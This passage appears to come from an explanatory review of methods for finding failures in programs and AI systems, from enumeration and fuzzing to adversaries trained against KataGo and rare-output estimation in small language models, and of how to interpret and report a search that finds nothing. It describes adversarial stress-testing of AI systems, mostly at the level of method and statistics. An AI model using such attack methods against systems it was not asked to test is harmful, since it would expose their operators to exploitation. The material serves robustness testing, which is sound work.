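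Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, compared language models with classical methods at choosing numbers for spacecraft controllers. Each controller came with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee of its behaviour that a program can check. On two of the three problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the standard classical methods in every run, but much of this apparent advantage arose because the classical methods were optimizing a different objective. A classical optimizer that aimed directly at the same objective as the models closed most of the gap. On docking there was no detectable difference, and on pursuing a moving target the optimizer beat Sol and came slightly behind Astra.

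Jain and colleagues gave every method the same number of proposals. This favors the language models, which took seconds to minutes per proposal, while a check took milliseconds. The researchers also tested the procedure without its rule that the loop keeps designs with a valid certificate. Every run with the rule produced new certified designs, and no run without it did.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) removed a different part. It compared a system in which the model could write and run its own experiments between official evaluations with an otherwise identical system in which it could not. On bin packing and job scheduling, the version with experiments produced better programs on average with each of three models, over five runs per model. Its cost advantage was less consistent and depended on the model and the budget. Because only one part changed, this is better evidence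 of what experiments add than a comparison of two entirely different systems would be.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods using the experiments described so far. "Largest domain shown" means the largest set of inputs on which researchers used the method, even if the method did not cover the whole set.

| Method | Access | Oracle | Feedback signal | Largest domain shown | Typical cost | Tends to miss | Faulty adder |
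|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Outputs | Exact calculation or tablebase | None | 4.3 billion floating-point numbers | Number of inputs times the victim's running time | Failures beyond the size or setting tested | Certain to find it, within 12 days at a million questions a second |
| Random sampling | Outputs | Any fast automatic check | None | Ten-digit addition, 10²⁰ questions | Hundreds to millions of runs | Rare failures | 222,000 questions on average |
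| Evolutionary search and fuzzing | Outputs, activations or code coverage | Crash, exact check or metamorphic relation | Score or new coverage | Input files for programs such as OpenSSL and PHP | Often 24 hours per run | Failures that give no sign of partial progress | 270 tries with the right score, 222,000 with pass or fail |
| Trained adversary | The victim's moves, or gray-box access | Result of the game | Wins and predictions about the game | Full-size Go | 20 to 2,200 GPU-days for Go | Mistakes that don't change the winner, and other ways to win | First reward after 222,000 questions, far sooner with a curriculum |
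| Generator programs written by a language model | Outputs | Exact solver or scoring code | Score of the generated input | Gasoline puzzle with 124 canisters | Hundreds to thousands of model requests | Irregular failures | One program gives a failing question for every width |
| Direct proposals by a language model | Code, documentation or a problem statement | Software check, often of a property the model chose | None needed | Polynomial maps with 360 coefficients | About $6 per bug report | Faults that people rarely think of | 999,999 + 1, probably among the first tries |

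The costs vary widely within a row. *The Little Scientist* (2026), for example, reports that FunSearch used two million programs and cost $800 to $1,400 on a single instance of one mathematical problem, far more than the bin-packing and gasoline searches used. The paper's own search needed 2,100 model requests, on a different task.

### Combining methods

The methods miss different failures, so dividing the budget between them usually works better than spending it all on one. Suppose an adder has both the long-carry fault and the identical-numbers fault, and the budget is 100,000 questions. Random sampling alone has a 36% chance of finding the first fault and a 9.5% chance of finding the second. If 2,000 of the questions go to the chain-length search instead, it is practically certain to find the long-carry fault, and the chance of finding the identical-numbers fault falls only to 9.3%.

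The Magma results agree with this. In week-long runs, the fuzzer MOPT-AFL triggered 11 bugs after the first day that honggfuzz never triggered, even though honggfuzz was faster during that day. The seven fuzzers together also triggered more bugs in a day than the best one did alone, but they used seven times as much computing. The results show that different fuzzers miss different bugs, but not that running all seven is the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

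The methods can also supply each other with inputs and scores. A sensible order is to start with the cheapest:

1. Enumerate the small cases. This finds the simple failures and provides solved cases for testing the other searches.

2. Draw a random sample, with extra questions of the kinds most likely to fail. Its result is the baseline for everything that follows.

3. Ask a language model for likely failures and for properties that should hold. Its suggestions can serve as seeds for mutation, and a suspicion such as "long carries may fail" can become a score.

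4. Run an evolutionary search from those seeds. Around a known failure, mutation quickly shows how far the fault extends, and a generator program can then test whether the same pattern holds at larger sizes.

5. Train an adversary if the victim makes a series of decisions and the budget allows. This is the most expensive step, and a single run can get stuck.

The searcher should then test the whole combination on planted failures that were not used to choose its settings. Otherwise the settings may be tuned to the test failures, and the measured success rate will be too high.

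## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing

Even a search that finds every planted failure may end without a counterexample, which is called a null result. The conclusion depends on how the search chose its inputs. If it ran every input, the claim is true for those inputs. If it drew inputs at random, the tester can calculate how common failures could still be. If it used earlier results to choose new inputs, as evolutionary search and adversary training do, the tester can't calculate this from the number of tries alone.

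Testers tried every position on their list for four small endgames and found no mistakes by Leela Chess Zero. Because the search was exhaustive, it could have missed a mistake only in positions left off the list, such as mirror images of the tested positions, or where the oracle was wrong.

### The 3/n rule for random samples

If a fraction p of inputs fails, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

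(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. The faulty adder fails on 4.5 questions in a million, well below that bound, and would pass all 100,000 tests 64% of the time. The 95% describes the method, because if the true rate were above the bound, all 100,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. The sum 999,999 + 1 is extremely rare among random questions, but a program that counts up from zero by adding 1 will reach it on its millionth step.

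The tests must also be independent. The Chomp programs' 793 correct moves don't establish a failure rate below 3/793, or 0.4%, because moves from the same game are related. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### No wins in 50 games

The same reasoning applies to games between two fixed players. After KataGo's first repair, the old cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues use exact two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no wins, the upper end of the interval for the adversary's win rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or about 7%.

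Against the same network at 11 visits, the adversary won 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8%. At that rate it would lose 50 games in a row about one time in 20, so the 50 straight losses are only weak evidence that the extra visits made a difference.

The interval also applies only to the adversary at that stage of its training, and more training made it far more successful against the same network. Larger samples have the same limit. The pass adversary lost 1,000 straight games to the patched KataGo, but the patched network was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

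### Why adaptive searches have no such bound

Suppose a mutation search on the faulty adder scores inputs by the length of the carry chain. After about 216 tries, it will typically have four of the five columns right and have found no failure. The 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1.4%, but the next try has a 1.9% chance of finding a failure. For most questions, that chance was zero at the start. The earlier tries are a poor guide to the next one because the search has moved closer to the fault.

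The rule can also go wrong when a search never gets closer to a fault. For example, the chain-length search soon loses any chance of reaching a fault that occurs only when the two numbers are identical. After ten million tries without a failure, the rule would put the failure rate below 3 in 10 million, but the true rate is 1 in a million.

A tester who wants a bound on how common failures are can run a separate random sample alongside the adaptive search. The adaptive search can still find failures too rare to appear in the sample.

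### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers have tried to use the search itself to bound the residual risk, which Lee and Böhme define in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* as the probability that the next test finds a new bug. The discovery probability is the probability that the next test finds either a new bug or new coverage. It is an upper bound on the residual risk because it includes the probability of finding a new bug.

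Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) estimates the discovery probability with a formula from ecology, where researchers want to know how many species they have yet to see. The fuzzer's inputs are the sampled animals, and each kind of behaviour is a species. If s species have appeared exactly once in n samples, the estimate is

probability that the next sample is a new species ≈ s/n

If the other n − 1 inputs had come first, an input would have been new only if its species appears once. This is true of s of the n inputs, so s/n estimates the probability that the next input will belong to a new species. This is called the Good–Turing estimator.

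Suppose a tester draws 100,000 questions for the adder at random and sorts them into the 729 carry classes. On average, about 20 classes will appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next question belongs to a new class is about 2 in 10,000. This is nearly seven times looser than the 3/n bound, because it counts every new class and most of them are harmless. The estimator is more useful for deciding whether to continue. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using related methods to predict how much a given number of extra tests would reduce the risk.

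Risk can remain even when the estimate is zero. If the adder handles every column with the same few lines of code, each line has run thousands of times after 10,000 questions, so s is zero, but the long-carry fault may still be there. A rule that stops the search when coverage stops growing would fail in the same way. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, discusses a rule of this type, which might stop a run when it finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. Stopping then is a sensible way to save computing, but the slow growth in coverage is weak evidence that no bugs remain.

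The estimator also assumes that inputs are drawn independently, which is not true of most modern fuzzers. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer saves useful inputs, so an estimate from past inputs tends to be too low. They introduced two classes of estimators to correct for this.

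Researchers are still working out how accurate such corrections are. Estimates of the maximum coverage a fuzzer could reach, which use similar statistics, have tended to be too low. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing these estimators on artificial programs whose true maximum is known, and checking whether the estimates change when the tester groups the inputs differently. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examine a proposal that the bias is smallest when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026). They point out that this proposal has been hard to test rigorously because known true values are lacking.

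Even an accurate estimate of residual risk concerns the fuzzer's next input, which may be very different from a user's. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) therefore applies the same estimator to beta testing, where the sample comes from the people who will use the software. It also notes that the unseen share cannot be estimated consistently without further assumptions.

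### Estimating the probability of an output nobody has seen

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how to estimate the frequency of a rare output from a sample too small to contain it. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The inputs were random sequences from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words.

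The reference values came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. The 256 tokens chosen for the test were ones the model ranked first between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so most of these tokens would never rank first in an ordinary sample of that size.

Their best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. For example, the faulty adder fails on 1.13% of questions in the earlier test, which gave each column a 50% chance of being altered to add up to 9. Every failing question is 2,516 times as likely in this sample as in an ordinary one, so the estimated failure rate is 1.13% / 2,516, or 4.5 in a million. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 113 failures, enough to estimate the rate to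 within about 10%.

The estimate can be too low if the search rarely tries the inputs that cause failures. Altered questions contain identical numbers 1/64 as often as ordinary questions. If the adder failed only on identical numbers, the 10,000 questions would almost certainly include no failures, and the estimate would be zero.

Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not need to find a failure. It splits the network's internal values on each run into two parts and treats them as independent, so it can pair the first part from any run with the second part from any run. The 65,536 runs then give 4.3 billion combinations.

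The same trick works on the adder. Among 10,000 random questions, about 45 carry from the units through the hundreds, and in about 10 the other three columns each add up to 9. Multiplying the two rates gives a failure rate of 4.5 in a million, although the sample has a 96% chance of containing no failure. This works because the columns of a random question are independent, which may not be true of the parts of a network's internal values.

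Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. But many of the estimates were zero, which their scoring rule could not handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers for other tokens. A tester facing an unknown failure would not have those answers.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment and fixed an error in the public QLD code. The importance sampling methods often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens. QLD did better on average, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

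Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones, as in the adder's failure rate of 0.45 × 0.1⁵. It starts with 2,000 sets of internal values, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with altered copies of those it kept, and repeats. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more, and each took 300 to 400 times as long to compute.

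Neither method was accurate on individual tokens. Across tokens, the standard deviation of the error ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of 4 to a factor of more than 1,000. Yet repeated runs on the same token typically differed by no more than about 25%, so agreement between runs is little evidence that an estimate is right.

The new method depends heavily on an assumption about how often extreme internal values occur. Parulekar and Liu checked this on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs. When they assumed a bell curve, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of the 12 tokens. Their usual assumption, which makes extreme values more common, gave an estimate that low for only one token, and an assumption that makes them more common still did so for none. A tester without reference values would have had no easy way to choose among the three assumptions.

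The reference values are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion is expected to appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%. The errors of the methods are much larger than this.

Parulekar and Liu found that their method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and that QLD did better when underestimates counted much more. After a null result, underestimating the risk is usually the more serious mistake, which favours QLD. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification, and they tested only small models on random sequences of independent tokens, with outputs one token long.

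### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach extrapolates from the inputs that came closest to failing. A language model that picks its words partly at random may give an unwanted output to one query once in 100 million attempts and to another once in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures these probabilities for a sample of queries and uses the largest to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

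The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It assumes that the logarithm of the worst probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of a million will have a probability of 10^(−0.5), or about 32%.

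The method fits its line to only the ten largest probabilities, so the forecast depends on which queries happened to be sampled, and the sample may be too small to show how the extreme cases behave. The method also needs questions with a small but nonzero chance of failure. The faulty adder either always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, so 100,000 questions it answered correctly would provide nothing to extrapolate from.

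*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above some threshold. If one query in 10,000 is that risky, 20,000 new queries have an 86% chance of including at least one. The calculation assumes that the new queries are drawn independently from the tested distribution, so it poorly describes someone who keeps adjusting a query until it works. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies extreme value theory to fuzzing, where the inputs are not independent either.

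### Is a null result evidence of robustness?

One view is that a failed search mainly reflects the limits of the searcher. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so if it never wins, the true value could still be anything. Tseng and colleagues, for example, attributed the apparent robustness of three victims in their nine rounds to adversaries that had got stuck.

The other view is that robustness in practice means robustness against opponents with limited resources. *Assurances in Software Testing* treats residual risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's, will find a vulnerability the tester missed. Tseng and colleagues count a victim as more robust if it takes more compute to train an adversary that beats it. On this definition, a failed search with a large budget is relevant evidence of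 robustness.

This definition suits Go, where the stricter claim that a system has no weaknesses was never plausible. Wang and colleagues point out that perfect play is intractable, so KataGo must have weaknesses, and the open question is how hard they are to find. But a failed search doesn't show that an attack needs more compute than the search used, because a better search might need less. A later adversary showed this for KataGo's December 2023 network.

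The disagreement is mostly about how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. If that chance is s, and the search never raises a false alarm, a null result multiplies the odds that the victim has no such failure by

1 / (1 − s)

In KataGo's nine rounds, three of the nine adversaries did poorly against victims that were in fact vulnerable. If that is typical, s, the chance that a search finds a weakness that exists, is about two-thirds, and one null result multiplies the odds that the victim is robust by 3. Someone who thought the victim equally likely to be robust or not should then be 75% confident that it is robust. Three independent null results would multiply the odds by 27, but adversaries trained by the same method from the same starting point are not independent.

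Planted faults help to estimate s, but only for faults like the planted ones. If a search finds 99% of the planted faults, s would be 0.99, and finding nothing in the victim would multiply the odds that it has no fault by 100. But if the search can't reach half of the victim's possible faults, s is about 0.5 and the odds only double.

For some victims s is practically zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. The probability of a particular hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, but no feasible search can find an input that produces it. A failed search, however long, is therefore not evidence that no such input exists.

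When a well-tested search finds nothing, that is evidence against the kinds of failure it has been shown to find, but only very weak evidence against other kinds. A larger search budget doesn't help if the search cannot reach those failures.

### How to report a null result

*Assurances in Software Testing* recommends that a security certificate state the conditions under which its guarantee holds. The same should apply to any null result. After round 5 of KataGo's training, for example, it would have been accurate to report that one adversary, after 862 GPU-days, still did poorly against victims using 16 or more visits, but false to conclude that the victim was robust.

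A useful report gives:

1. the victim's version and settings, and the claim being tested
2. the oracle and any errors it is known to make
3. each search method, its starting point and its access to the victim
4. the budget for each method, including tuning and abandoned runs
5. the planted failures that the search found and those it missed
6. the inputs that no search reached.

For a repaired version of the faulty adder, a report with made-up results might read:

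Three searches found no errors in version 2 of the adder, which takes two whole numbers of up to six digits and always gives the same answer to the same question. The searches had access only to the adder's outputs, and the testers checked every answer with exact integer arithmetic. The first search ran all 10 billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits in just under three hours, which establishes that this version is correct for all of them. The second drew 3 million pairs at random from all 10¹² possible pairs, which shows with 95% confidence that the adder fails on at most one pair in a million. The third started from 20 random questions and changed one digit at a time, favouring long carries, for 5,000 tries each. Its 100,000 tries do not give a bound on the failure rate. There were no tuning runs or abandoned runs. The testers also ran all three searches, with the same budgets, on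 30 copies of the adder with planted faults. The searches exposed all ten copies that failed on long carries and all ten that failed when the two numbers were identical, but none of the ten that each failed on a single randomly chosen question. About 99% of the possible questions were never run, all of them with at least one six-digit number, so the results do not establish that the adder is correct for all pairs with up to six digits. The testers did not try negative numbers, decimals or numbers with more than six digits.
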